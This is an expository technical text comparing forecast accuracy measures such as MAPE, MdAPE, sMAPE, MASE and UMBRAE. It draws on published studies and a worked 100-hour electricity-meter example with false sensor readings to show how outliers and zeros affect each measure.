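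Which forecaster does best can depend on whether the score covers only the extremes that occurred or also penalizes false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model missed 47% of the heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not occur. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, and 29% of those it forecast did not occur. The physics-based model generally did best when the score covered only observed records, but when the score also penalized false alarms, it did considerably worse than the AI models on forecasts further ahead.

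That second score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues caution that it may not suit users for whom a missed hazard does more harm than a false alarm. Publishing the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately is safer, because a grid operator and a factory manager can then each weigh the two errors by the harm they would cause.

Counting events also requires a rule for timing. Suppose a forecaster predicts a surge to 250 kW one hour late. The APE is about 80% in the surge hour and 400% in the next, when the load is back at 50 kW. A forecaster who never predicts the surge avoids the second error, so the MAPE penalizes a slightly late warning more than no warning. For floods, *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) reports the time of the forecast peak minus the time of the observed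 peak, in six-hour steps, so a positive value means the forecast peak was late.

*Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) describes a complete procedure for counting events. It applies the following steps to both the recorded and the forecast number of customers without power:

1. Smooth the series with a five-hour moving average.
2. Mark every stretch in which the smoothed value is at least 50,000 customers, and merge stretches that are no more than 24 hours apart.
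3. Record the time and size of the highest unsmoothed value in each stretch.
4. Match each forecast event with the nearest recorded one within a fixed tolerance, between 6 and 48 hours.

Unmatched recorded events are misses, and unmatched forecast events are false alarms. The smoothing also keeps some false readings from counting as events. For example, if a single false value of 200,000 appears among zeros, the five-hour average is only 40,000. A longer fault would still count, and a drop-out in the middle of a real outage could hide part of it. But there are usually few events, so an evaluator can check each one against other records, which would be impractical for thousands of hourly APEs.

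## Studies that compared the mean and the median

Researchers have used economic series, sales forecasts and population projections to study how often the choice between the MAPE and the MdAPE changes a conclusion about real forecasts. This can't be worked out from the formulas, which show only how far a few extreme errors can move the MAPE and how much the MdAPE leaves out. The studies' results favour the median less clearly than the worked examples do.

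### Ranking methods on 191 series

After the M-competition, Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE ranking. Armstrong and Collopy, who recount this episode, tested which error measures give similar rankings of forecasting methods when the sample of series changes.

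They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition and split each group into five subsamples of 18 annual or about 20 quarterly series. In each subsample, they ranked the forecasting methods by accuracy on each of six measures, using 11 methods for the annual series and 13 for the quarterly ones. Three of the measures were the MAPE, the MdAPE and the RMSE. The other three compare a method with the naive forecast. Percent Better is the share of series on which the method has the smaller error, and the remaining two are the median and the geometric mean of the ratio of the method's error to the naive forecast's error.

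A reliable measure should rank the methods in much the same order in all five subsamples. Armstrong and Collopy checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the average correlation over the ten pairs of subsamples.

| Measure | Quarterly, 1 ahead | Quarterly, 8 ahead | Annual, 1 ahead | Annual, 6 ahead | Average |
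|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Median relative error | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| MAPE | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| MdAPE | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| RMSE | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

Armstrong and Collopy were surprised to find that the MdAPE was less reliable than the MAPE on average. This result is evidence against always preferring the median. The MdAPE may have been less reliable because a median can vary more from sample to sample than a mean when extreme values are rare.

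The averages combine very different results. The MAPE was far more reliable on the quarterly series, the two measures were almost equally reliable one year ahead, and the MdAPE was far more reliable six years ahead. Perhaps long-range forecasts produce more of the extreme errors that distort a mean, but the study didn't test this. With only five subsamples in each setting, a difference of 0.10 between the two averages is weak evidence for preferring either measure.

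### What 55 series against 49 means

To make the correlations easier to grasp, Armstrong and Collopy converted them into sample sizes. They started from Percent Better, which had a correlation of 0.82 with 18 annual series one year ahead, and computed

$$Z = r\sqrt{N-1} = 0.82 \times \sqrt{17} = 3.38$$

They then asked how large $N$ would have to be for each of the other measures to reach the same $Z$. The MdAPE, with a correlation of 0.46, would need 55 series; the MAPE, with 0.49, would need 49; and the RMSE, with 0.26, would need 170. The two relative measures would need only 18 or 19.

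In the usual significance test for a rank correlation, $N$ is the number of items ranked, which here would be the 11 forecasting methods. Armstrong and Collopy used the number of series instead, so their results are better understood as a restatement of the correlations than as a guide to how much data to collect.

They also come from the only setting in which the MAPE and the MdAPE were nearly equal. For quarterly forecasts one step ahead, the same formula, with 20 series for Percent Better, gives about 21 series for the MAPE and 350 for the MdAPE. For annual forecasts six years ahead, it gives 116 for the MAPE and 18 for the MdAPE.

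### Agreement between the measures

Percent Better had the most stable rankings, but it ignores the size of the errors. Because a reliable measure can still be invalid, Armstrong and Collopy also examined whether the six measures agreed with one another. They reasoned that measures of the same thing should converge as the sample grows.

The average correlation between two measures' rankings of the methods rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with all 90. But the correlation between the MAPE and MdAPE rankings fell from 0.83 to 0.73, one of only two correlations that fell. With 90 series, the MdAPE rankings were almost the same as those from the two relative measures, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.97. The corresponding correlations for the MAPE were 0.70 and 0.79.

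A second check doesn't support taking this as evidence that the MdAPE gave the right order and the MAPE did not. Armstrong and Collopy averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus. Across the four settings, the MAPE's rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 with that consensus, and the MdAPE's had 0.89. Some of this agreement is built in because each measure contributed to the consensus, but that applies equally to both.

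### Why they still recommended the MdAPE

Armstrong and Collopy rated every measure on five criteria. Their ratings for the two percentage measures were:

| Criterion | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fair | Fair |
| Construct validity (does it measure accuracy?) | Good | Good |
| Protection against outliers | Poor | Good |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Good | Poor |
| Relationship to decisions | Fair | Fair |

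Armstrong and Collopy based only the ratings for reliability and construct validity on the tests with 191 series. They describe the other ratings as their subjective judgments. The MAPE and the MdAPE received different ratings on only two criteria, both of them subjective. The judgments are sound, since they follow from the formulas, but the study is often cited as evidence that the MdAPE is superior, which its measurements did not show.

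Armstrong and Collopy's recommendation depends on the task. Choosing between finished methods requires protection against outliers but little sensitivity. For this task, they recommend the median relative error when there are few series, because it was more reliable. With many series, reliability matters less because even a noisy measure has enough data to become stable. They then prefer the MdAPE, because percentages are somewhat closer to practical decisions than ratios to a naive forecast. In one of their other tests, they used the MdAPE ranking from all 90 annual series as a stand-in for the true ranking.

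The median error is less useful for tuning a model, because it may not change at all when an analyst adjusts a parameter slightly. Armstrong and Collopy found medians "of little value" for this when they developed their rule-based forecasting system. The MAPE does change, but it favours low forecasts, so they recommend the geometric mean relative error instead.

### Whole series and single readings

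Armstrong and Collopy state several limits of their study that matter for sensor data. For a single series, they advise choosing a measure that suits the decision at hand. They used only economic and demographic data and do not know whether the results apply to other kinds of data. They also exclude cases where large errors are the main concern, such as electricity shortages.

Each series supplied only one error at each forecast horizon, so an outlier was a whole series on which a method did unusually badly or well, not a single bad reading. The paper mentions a recording mistake as one possible cause, but the researchers neither added mistakes to the data nor counted those already there. The correlations therefore can't show how either measure behaves when a known share of the data is contaminated.

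### Sales forecasts that managers adjusted

The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts. In many companies, software forecasts each product's sales and managers then adjust the numbers, for example because they know about a promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that these adjustments improved accuracy on average in three companies, but that raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

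Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, note that the MAPE improved overall in that study, but in certain settings the adjustments improved the MdAPE and worsened the MAPE. They examined this conflict using an extended data set from one of the companies, a European maker of household and personal-care products. The data cover 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007 and include 4,779 adjusted monthly forecasts. The table compares the software's forecasts with the managers' versions.

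| | Raised (3,394) | Lowered (1,385) | All (4,779) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9 → 61.5% | 70.5 → 45.1% | 47.9 → 56.9% |
| MAPE after 2% trimming | 31.0 → 40.6% | 48.7 → 30.1% | 34.5 → 37.2% |
| MdAPE | 25.5 → 20.7% | 23.9 → 17.3% | 25.0 → 20.0% |
| Adjustments that reduced the error | 53.5% | 66.1% | 57.1% |

The managers' adjustments reduced the MdAPE by a fifth but increased the MAPE by almost as much. Whether a company kept or abolished the adjustments would therefore depend on which measure it used to judge its managers.

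The disagreement comes entirely from the raised forecasts. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units for each of four months, and a manager who expects promotions raises every forecast to 200. In three of the months, the promotions take place and sales are 200 each month. In the fourth, the promotion does not take place and sales are 50.

| | Software | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| APEs | 50, 50, 50, 100% | 0, 0, 0, 300% |
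| MAPE | 62.5% | 75% |
| MdAPE | 50% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 87.5 units | 37.5 units |

The manager's forecasts miss by less than half as many units on average, but their MAPE is higher because the one bad forecast came when sales were low. The MdAPE correctly ranks the manager's forecasts as better, but it gives them a perfect score of 0% even though one was four times the actual sales.

The real data show the same pattern in milder form. Davydenko and Fildes also compared the mean absolute error for each product before and after adjustment, and found an average improvement of 10% overall, 29% for lowered forecasts and only 4% for raised ones. The MdAPE for raised forecasts fell by 19%. This correctly indicated an improvement, at least for a company whose losses grow in proportion to the units missed, but overstated its size, because the typical adjustment helped and the median doesn't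 reflect how badly some of the others turned out.

Trimming 2% of the APEs to remove extreme cases did not resolve the conflict, because the MAPE still rose overall, by 2.7 percentage points instead of 9.0. Many ordinary months had sales smaller than the forecast's error, so their APEs were above 100%. Months without sales were not the cause, since their APE can't be calculated, and they made up only 4% of the original cases.

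Davydenko and Fildes object that the median mostly reflects the better half of the forecasts, so it can mislead whenever two methods have differently shaped error distributions. They do not conclude that companies should switch to it. In *Forecast Error Measures* (2016), they add that it is difficult to test whether a difference between two MdAPEs is statistically significant.

### County populations

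Demographers have had the same argument about forecasts for US counties, where one small, fast-growing county can have a very large percentage error. Tayman and Swanson (1999), in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, use a sample of county forecasts to argue that the MAPE overstates the error. They recommend replacing it with M-estimators, a family of averages that give extreme values less weight. They prefer these to the median because M-estimators still use most of the information about the errors.

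In *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, Rayer (2004) projected the populations of 2,482 counties between 1900 and 2000 with ten simple techniques, looking 10 to 50 years ahead and using 10 to 50 years of history. The MAPE exceeded the MdAPE by 30 to 40% on average, but both led to similar conclusions.

A gap of that size can occur without faulty data. If APEs follow an exponential distribution, the mean is $1/\ln 2$, or 1.44, times the median. If the percentage errors are normally distributed around zero, it is 1.18 times the median. The managers' sales forecasts had a ratio of 2.8, and the 100-hour example with five drop-outs to 0.5 kW has a ratio of 52. A ratio of 1.4 is probably due to ordinary skewness, while a ratio of 50 almost certainly comes from a few tiny actual values or absurd forecasts.

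In a footnote, Rayer reports errors for the exponential technique, which assumes that a county will keep growing at its past rate. For projections 50 years ahead based on 10 years of history, the MAPE was in the millions of percent. It fell below 10,000% with 20 years of history and to 612% with 40 years. The MdAPE improved only marginally as the history lengthened.

Compounding explains the huge values. If a county grew tenfold in one decade, the technique predicts that it will grow 100,000-fold over the next five decades. If its population instead stayed the same, this one county would add about 4,000 percentage points to the average error for all 2,482 counties.

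Here the median hid useful information. The actuals were census counts and the large errors came from the forecasts, so the high MAPE was a valid warning about using the exponential technique with a short history. The same warning would be false if the high MAPE came from a meter dropping out. Rayer makes a similar point in general terms, writing that "an inflated MAPE provides important information", although the paper reports medians because they are more useful for comparing techniques.

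In *Population forecast accuracy*, Rayer (2007) compared the MAPE, the MdAPE and an M-estimator on a century of county data to see whether the choice of measure matters in practice. In rare cases, extreme outliers made the MAPE meaningless. In all other cases, using another measure would not have fundamentally changed the evaluation. Where the measures differed, it was not always clear that the robust ones were more correct.

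This is strong evidence for population forecasts, but the exception is more relevant to sensors. A loose cable can make a sensor record a false zero, which doesn't happen in a census. In the wireless deployments that Sharma and colleagues examined, up to a fifth of the samples were faulty, so outliers that are rare in demography may be common in sensor data.

### Agreement in large samples

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion to Rayer's for forecasting methods in general. It reviews the measures that researchers and companies use most and compares the rankings they produce in a large-scale study. The rankings differed little, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage measures. This fits the earlier finding that most measures agreed with each other more closely on 90 series than on 18.

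But the study looked at average ranks, which limit the effect of outliers. If methods are ranked on each series separately, a method can do no worse than last place on any of them, however large its error. Agreement on ranks also doesn't show how large the errors are. The same few drop-outs might give every forecaster a MAPE of several hundred percent, and the order could still be correct, but those scores wouldn't show whether any of the forecasts was good enough to use.

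The MAPE and the MdAPE can disagree even in a large sample. They ranked the managers and the software in opposite orders across the 4,779 adjusted sales forecasts. More data reduce random differences between the measures, but don't remove a difference that exists because one forecaster makes many small errors and a few huge ones while the other makes mostly medium ones.

### Reliability with a faulty meter

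None of these comparisons scored forecasts against sensor records with known faults. Even the fault benchmark by Windmann and colleagues does not alter the actual values. A direct test would take a record that a second instrument has confirmed, replace a known share of the actual values with drop-outs, spikes or stuck values, and score the same forecasts against the original and altered records.

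The hypothetical meter illustrates what such a test might find if it used Armstrong and Collopy's criterion of reliability. Suppose the 100-hour block is repeated many times with the same forecasts. In some blocks the meter works throughout, and in the others its reading drops to 0.5 kW for one hour, when the original forecast is 55 kW. The competing forecast is again a flat 40 kW.

| | MAPE, original | MAPE, flat 40 kW | MdAPE, original | MdAPE, flat 40 kW |
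|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| One drop-out | 119.0% | 98.8% | 10.3% | 20.0% |

One false reading in a hundred is enough to reverse the MAPE ranking, so the forecaster ranked first changes from block to block depending on whether the meter failed. Ranking by MdAPE identifies the better forecaster every time. Armstrong and Collopy found the opposite on average because their series rarely, if ever, contained errors of 10,000%. Outliers therefore had little effect on the mean, and the median's own variability mattered more.

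The example is also an easy test of the median, because the two forecasters' true errors differ by a factor of two. If their MdAPEs were 10.1% and 10.3%, ordinary variation between blocks could reverse their ranking as easily as it did on the quarterly series, whether or not the meter was faulty.

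## Other measures that tolerate outliers or zeros

Taking the median is one way to keep a few bad readings from dominating the score. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, sorts more than 40 error measures by how they measure each error, what they divide it by and how they combine the results. The MdAPE differs from the MAPE only in how it combines the results. The alternatives below change the denominator, the function applied to each error or the way errors are averaged, or they compare the forecast with a simple benchmark. In the formulas, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$ is the error at time $t$.

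### Changing the denominator

The most direct remedy for near-zero actuals is to divide by something else. The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) adds the forecast to the denominator:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

Symmetric MAPE divides each absolute error by the average of the absolute forecast and the absolute reading. The error can't exceed the sum of those two values, so no hour contributes more than 200%. With a forecast of 55 kW, a drop-out to 0.5 kW and a spike to 5,000 kW each produce an error of about 196%. If 5% of the readings are false, they add at most ten percentage points to the mean.

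Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast gets the maximum sMAPE of 200%, however close it was, and a forecast of zero gives 0/0. The measure also isn't symmetric around the actual value. If the actual is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%, so sMAPE slightly favours high forecasts.

sMAPE also has more than one definition. The M3-competition, a later contest on 3,003 series, used a version without the absolute values in the denominator, which made no difference because all its data were positive. The absolute values do matter when the data contain negative placeholder codes. If the meter in the 100-hour example stores −9999 in the five faulty hours, each of those hours contributes about −202% to the average, and the sMAPE is −1.1%, lower than the 0% of a perfect forecast.

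A modified version, msMAPE, stops the denominator from falling below a fixed floor, usually 0.6. The floor makes the score depend on the unit. With a working meter, the forecasts in the example have an msMAPE of 9.5% if the data are in kilowatts. In megawatts, every denominator would be below the floor, so the floor replaces it and the same forecasts score 1.7%.

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides only once, after adding everything up:

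$$\text{WAPE} = 100\times\frac{\sum_t |e_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|}$$

Unlike the MAPE, the WAPE is distorted more by spikes than by drop-outs, because it weights each hour's APE by that hour's share of the total load. Five drop-outs to 0.5 kW have only 0.05% of the weight, but their APEs are so large that they still raise the WAPE from 10.1% to 15.8%. Even if the meter logs exact zeros, the WAPE can't go above 15.9%. Five spikes to 5,000 kW have 84% of the weight and an APE of about 99% each, so they raise the WAPE to 84.7%.

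Hewamalage and colleagues suggest leaving outliers out of the denominator, because one huge actual value makes every other error look negligible. This makes sense when the forecast errors at the outliers are worth keeping. When the outliers are false spikes, it distorts the result further, because the average error of 252 kW still includes the spikes but is divided by an average load of 50 kW, which gives 504%. The evaluator must also leave the false readings out of the numerator.

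The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by $d$, the naive forecast's average error on the training history. For a history with readings $h_1$ to $h_T$, this is the average change from one reading to the next:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{(|e_1|+\dots+|e_n|)/n}{d} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{|h_2-h_1|+\dots+|h_T-h_{T-1}|}{T-1}$$

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and considered it the best measure available, because it is finite unless all past values are equal. It can handle zeros and negative values in the test data, so it also works for temperatures in Celsius.

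To apply it to the example, suppose the history covers 1,000 hours in which the load changed by 5 kW per hour on average. While the meter works, the forecaster's mean absolute error of 5.05 kW gives a MASE of 1.01. A single spike to 5,000 kW in the history adds two jumps of about 4,950 kW, one up and one down, which raise the average change to 14.9 kW. The MASE falls to 0.34, and the forecaster seems three times as good although its forecasts and the test data are the same. Fifty separate drop-outs to 0.5 kW in the history lower the MASE only to about 0.53. A sensor that was stuck for half of the history roughly doubles the MASE from 1.01.

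A wrong scale doesn't change how forecasters rank on one sensor, because it divides all their errors by the same number. It does matter when an evaluator averages the MASE over several sensors, because the sensor with the worst outliers in its history then has the least influence on the average.

False readings in the test data can inflate the MASE because its numerator is a mean of absolute errors. One spike to 5,000 kW in the 100 test hours adds almost 10 to the MASE. With five spikes, the median of the scaled errors is 1.07, compared with a mean of 50.4. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that, even without faults, the MASE is often far above 1 for forecasts many steps ahead, because the denominator uses naive forecasts only one step ahead, which is an easier task.

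### Changing the error curve

Another approach keeps the ratio of miss to actual but bends it, so that enormous ratios count for less. Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, treat the APE as the slope of a line and measure the line's angle instead. Their mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) is

$$\text{MAAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\arctan\left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|$$

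The angle can't exceed 90 degrees, or $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$ radians, even when the slope is infinite. A reading of exactly zero therefore counts as 1.571, unless the forecast is also zero, in which case the ratio is undefined. False high readings count for less than half as much, because their APE stays below 100% and their angle below 45 degrees.

For small errors the angle is almost equal to the APE, so a MAAPE of 0.10 means roughly 10%. This reading fails for larger errors. An APE of 1,000% becomes 1.471 and an APE of 100,000% becomes 1.570, so the MAAPE hardly distinguishes between them. Few people outside the field would know how to interpret a score in radians.

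The *log accuracy ratio*, $\ln(\hat{y}_t/y_t)$, which Tofallis recommends, treats errors in both directions alike. A reading a hundred times too low or too high shifts it by 4.6. It has no upper limit but grows slowly, since a near-zero reading must shrink by a factor of 2.7 to add 1. Averaging the absolute logarithms and converting back to a percentage gives 9.9% for the working meter, 38.4% with the five drop-outs and 37.1% with the spikes.

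Tofallis squares the logarithms, as in ordinary least squares, and proves that a model fitted this way predicts the geometric mean. This makes the fitted model easy to interpret, but squaring removes much of the protection against outliers. The root mean square of the logarithms, converted in the same way, rises from 11.5% to 188% with the drop-outs and to 176% with the spikes.

Zero has no logarithm, so a common remedy is to add 1 to both values before taking logarithms, but this again makes the result depend on the unit. For an actual value of zero and a forecast of 55 kW, the error is 4.0 if the values are expressed in kilowatts and 10.9 if they are expressed in watts.

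The logarithm can also be combined with the median. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, wanted a measure for the flux of electrons in the Earth's radiation belts, which varies over several orders of magnitude and comes with bad data. They define the *median symmetric accuracy* as

$$\zeta = 100\left(\exp\left(\text{median}\left|\ln\frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|\right)-1\right)$$

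This is the median percentage error when the smaller of the two values is always the denominator. A forecast of twice the actual and a forecast of half the actual both have an error of 100%, whereas their APEs are 100% and 50%. (The paper prints the two MAPE figures for this case the wrong way round.)

In the 100-hour example, the forecasts are all too high, so $\zeta$ equals the MdAPE. For the flat forecast of 40 kW, $\zeta$ is 25% and the MdAPE is 20%, so $\zeta$ reduces the advantage of forecasting low. Like the MdAPE, $\zeta$ has a breakdown point of one half and ignores the size of the largest errors. It is undefined for a pair that contains a zero, but an evaluator can rank the pair last if only one of its values is zero.

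Morley and colleagues tested $\zeta$ on an artificial series by giving a random 10% of the forecasts eight times the usual spread of errors. $\zeta$ rose only from 22.71% to 22.79%, but the MAPE also hardly changed, rising from 24.33% to 24.71%. Neither result fits the test as described. A $\zeta$ of 22.71% implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 in the logarithm. With eight times that spread in a tenth of the points, $\zeta$ should be about 26% and the expected MAPE around 200%, so the actual contamination was probably much weaker than described. Regardless of this test, $\zeta$ resists outliers because it uses the median.

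### Changing the average

An evaluator who wants to keep ordinary APEs can combine them by something between the mean and the median. A *trimmed mean* sorts the APEs, drops a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. A *winsorised mean* keeps the same number of values but replaces those at each end with the nearest value that remains. If $g$ is the number of values affected at each end and $\text{APE}_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest APE, the two are

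$$\frac{1}{n-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{n-g}\text{APE}_{(i)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\left(g\,\text{APE}_{(g+1)}+\sum_{i=g+1}^{n-g}\text{APE}_{(i)}+g\,\text{APE}_{(n-g)}\right)$$

With 5% trimmed or winsorised at each end, both means are 10.6% in the example, for drop-outs and for spikes. This is slightly closer to the true 10.1% than the MdAPE, and both means use the sizes of most errors. But they work here only because the share of false readings happens to match the share trimmed. If the meter drops to 0.5 kW for a sixth hour, the trimmed mean rises to over 120% and the winsorised mean to over 600%. The evaluator must therefore choose a share larger than the share of false readings, which is usually unknown. Trimming also discards the forecaster's best hours along with the false readings.

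The share trimmed can affect how real forecasts rank. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting*, scored 23 methods on the M3-competition data with and without 3% trimming. Trimming moved ForecastPro, a commercial program, from 15th to 3rd place by root mean squared error.

The *geometric mean* of the APEs averages their logarithms:

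$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln \text{APE}_t\right)$$

Hewamalage and colleagues describe it as generally robust, and Davydenko and Fildes prefer it to the median because it uses all the errors, including those in the tails. In the example, it is 7.6% for the working meter, 10.9% with the drop-outs and 8.6% with the spikes.

If a single forecast matches the record exactly, the logarithm of its error is minus infinity and the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other errors are. Meters that store few decimals produce such matches by chance, and stuck sensors can produce long runs of them for the naive forecast. Leaving out the exact matches avoids the zero but discards the most accurate forecasts. If the same test contains both a zero APE and an infinite one, the geometric mean is undefined.

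Montaño Moreno, Palmer Pol and colleagues (2013), in *Using the R-MAPE index as a resistant measure of forecast accuracy*, propose a Huber estimator of the APEs, one of the M-estimators that Tayman and Swanson recommended for population forecasts. The resistant MAPE (R-MAPE) is the value $m$ that solves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\psi\left(\frac{\text{APE}_t-m}{s}\right)=0, \qquad \psi(u)=\max(-c,\min(u,c))$$

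Without the cap $c$, the solution would be the ordinary mean. The cap limits the influence of any APE more than $c \times s$ away from the centre. The scale $s$ is usually the median distance of the APEs from their own median, divided by 0.6745 so that it matches the standard deviation for normal data. A common choice for $c$ is 1.345.

With these settings, nothing exceeds the cap while the example's meter works, so the R-MAPE is 10.1%, the same as the MAPE. With five drop-outs, each false APE counts as if it were about 21%, and the R-MAPE is 10.7%. A sixth drop-out would change it only slightly, and unlike a trimmed mean, the R-MAPE doesn't require a guess about the number of bad readings. It does depend on the tuning constant, and with five drop-outs it is 11.3% if $c$ is 3. Montaño Moreno and colleagues don't state which constant they used, so their figures are hard to compare with those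 from other studies.

They applied the R-MAPE to forecasts of monthly electricity consumption in the Balearic Islands, with 40 test months and five models. For the best model, ARIMA, a classical statistical method, the R-MAPE was 3.64%, the MdAPE 3.42% and the MAPE 4.74%. All three measures ranked the five models in the same order. They conclude that the MAPE overstates the error, but whether it does depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. The APEs are skewed, so their mean is higher than their centre, and the MAPE is a fair estimate of that mean. They also note that two neural networks move from "good" to "highly accurate" under the R-MAPE, because their scores fall below 10%. That threshold comes from a table of typical MAPE values, so it doesn't apply to a measure that is lower by design.

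Demographers have also tried MAPE-R, which transforms the APEs to make their distribution roughly symmetric, takes the mean and transforms it back. When Morley and colleagues added outliers in their test, MAPE-R fell from about 15.0% to 14.3% because the outliers changed the transformation. MAPE-R is therefore a poor choice for data with faults, since it can fall when the errors get worse.

### Comparing with a benchmark forecast

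A *relative error* divides the forecaster's error by the error $e^*_t$ of a benchmark at the same time. The median relative absolute error (MdRAE), which Armstrong and Collopy recommended for small collections of series, is

$$\text{MdRAE} = \text{median}\left(\frac{|e_t|}{|e^*_t|}\right)$$

A value below 1 means the forecaster has the smaller error more than half the time. False readings affect this ratio differently from the APE. If the record is far from both forecasts, both errors are large and their ratio is usually moderate. With the flat 40 kW forecast as the benchmark, a spike to 5,000 kW gives ratios just below 1, and a drop-out to 0.5 kW gives ratios between 1.3 and 1.5. With five drop-outs, even the plain mean of the ratios rises only from 0.505 to 0.549.

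When the benchmark's error is close to or equal to zero, the relative error becomes huge or infinite, regardless of the forecaster's skill. In the M3-competition data, according to Chen and colleagues, the naive forecast ranks first among the 23 methods by mean relative error, but last by MAPE, sMAPE and the geometric mean of the relative errors. The Theta method, one of the best in the competition, had a mean relative error of 2.06 but a geometric mean of 0.72, because some of the naive errors were tiny. The geometric mean is also exposed to extreme ratios. Those for ForecastPro ranged from about 0.00002 to over 3,000, even without the zero and undefined errors.

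The median doesn't help if an outlier contaminates the benchmark. In the 100-hour example, the load never changes, so a naive forecast that repeats the last reading before the test is perfect, and the forecaster's MdRAE is infinite. If that one reading was a drop-out to 0.5 kW, the benchmark is wrong by 49.5 kW every hour and the MdRAE is 0.10, which makes the forecaster appear ten times as good as a benchmark that should have beaten it.

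Drift can also distort the comparison. If the meter reads 5% too low throughout, it records 47.5 kW. The flat 40 kW forecast appears to miss by 7.5 kW instead of 10, and the original forecaster's median miss grows from 5.05 to 7.55 kW. The MdRAE rises from 0.505 to 1.007, so the better forecaster appears slightly worse than the flat forecast.

The relative mean absolute error is the forecaster's mean absolute error divided by the benchmark's. Averaging before dividing avoids most divisions by near-zero errors. Spikes push the ratio towards 1 because errors on the same false readings then make up most of both averages. In the example, five spikes raise it from 0.505 to 0.979.

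Chen and colleagues limit the ratio instead. Their bounded relative absolute error adds the forecaster's error to the denominator, and the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error (UMBRAE) converts the average back to a ratio:

$$\text{MBRAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_t|}{|e_t|+|e^*_t|} \qquad\qquad \text{UMBRAE} = \frac{\text{MBRAE}}{1-\text{MBRAE}}$$

Each hour contributes between 0 and 1 to the average, and an hour in which both errors are zero counts as 0.5 by convention. A single perfect benchmark forecast therefore has little effect on the average. But if the benchmark is right in every hour and the forecaster never is, the average is 1 and the last step divides by zero.

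UMBRAE is easy to misread as a percentage reduction in mean absolute error. Chen and colleagues interpret a value of 0.8 as roughly 20% better than the benchmark. In the example with a working meter, UMBRAE is 0.448, which would be a 55% improvement by that interpretation, but the mean absolute error is 49.5% lower than the benchmark's. UMBRAE also depends on the benchmark, so two values are comparable only if the evaluators used the same one.

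### The tests of UMBRAE

In one of three artificial tests, Chen and colleagues examined how much an outlier changes error measures. They drew ten actual values from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the first set of forecasts had a MAPE of about 10%. Three more sets differed only in the eighth forecast, which was further off each time. From the first set to the last, the root mean squared error grew about 36-fold, and the mean absolute error and the MASE about 15-fold. The sMAPE, the geometric mean relative error and UMBRAE changed less, and UMBRAE changed least.

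The figures imply an error of roughly 4,000 on a quantity near 300. More importantly, the outlier was in the forecast, and the actuals were correct. An operator would want to know about such a forecast, so the measures that reacted strongly were arguably more useful. The test is also weak evidence about faulty sensors, because a false actual affects both the forecaster and the benchmark, while an absurd forecast affects only the forecaster.

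In the symmetry test, one forecast was 10% too high throughout and the other 10% too low. Only the sMAPE gave them different scores.

The scale test used the Fibonacci numbers from 2 to 144. The first forecast was 20% too high for every number. The second had the same ten absolute errors in reverse order, so it missed the 2 by 28.8, or 1,440%, and the 144 by only 0.4. The mean absolute error, the MASE and the geometric mean relative error were the same for both forecasts. The MAPE was 20% for the first and 239% for the second, and UMBRAE showed a moderate difference. The MdAPE, which the paper didn't include, would be 20% for the first and 22% for the second. Whether the forecasts should score equally depends on whether a miss of 28.8 is worse when the actual value is small.

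On the M3-competition data, UMBRAE ranked the 23 methods in the same order with and without 3% trimming. Its ranking was also almost identical to that of the geometric mean relative error, with a rank correlation of 0.995. UMBRAE's main advantage over the older measure is therefore that it needs no special treatment of zero errors.

### The hundred hours again, with sixteen measures

The table applies these measures to the 100-hour example with five false readings. The MASE uses the clean history, in which the average change is 5 kW, and the last four rows use the flat 40 kW forecast as the benchmark. In the column for exact zeros, an infinite error counts as the largest error for measures that depend on ranks or a cap.

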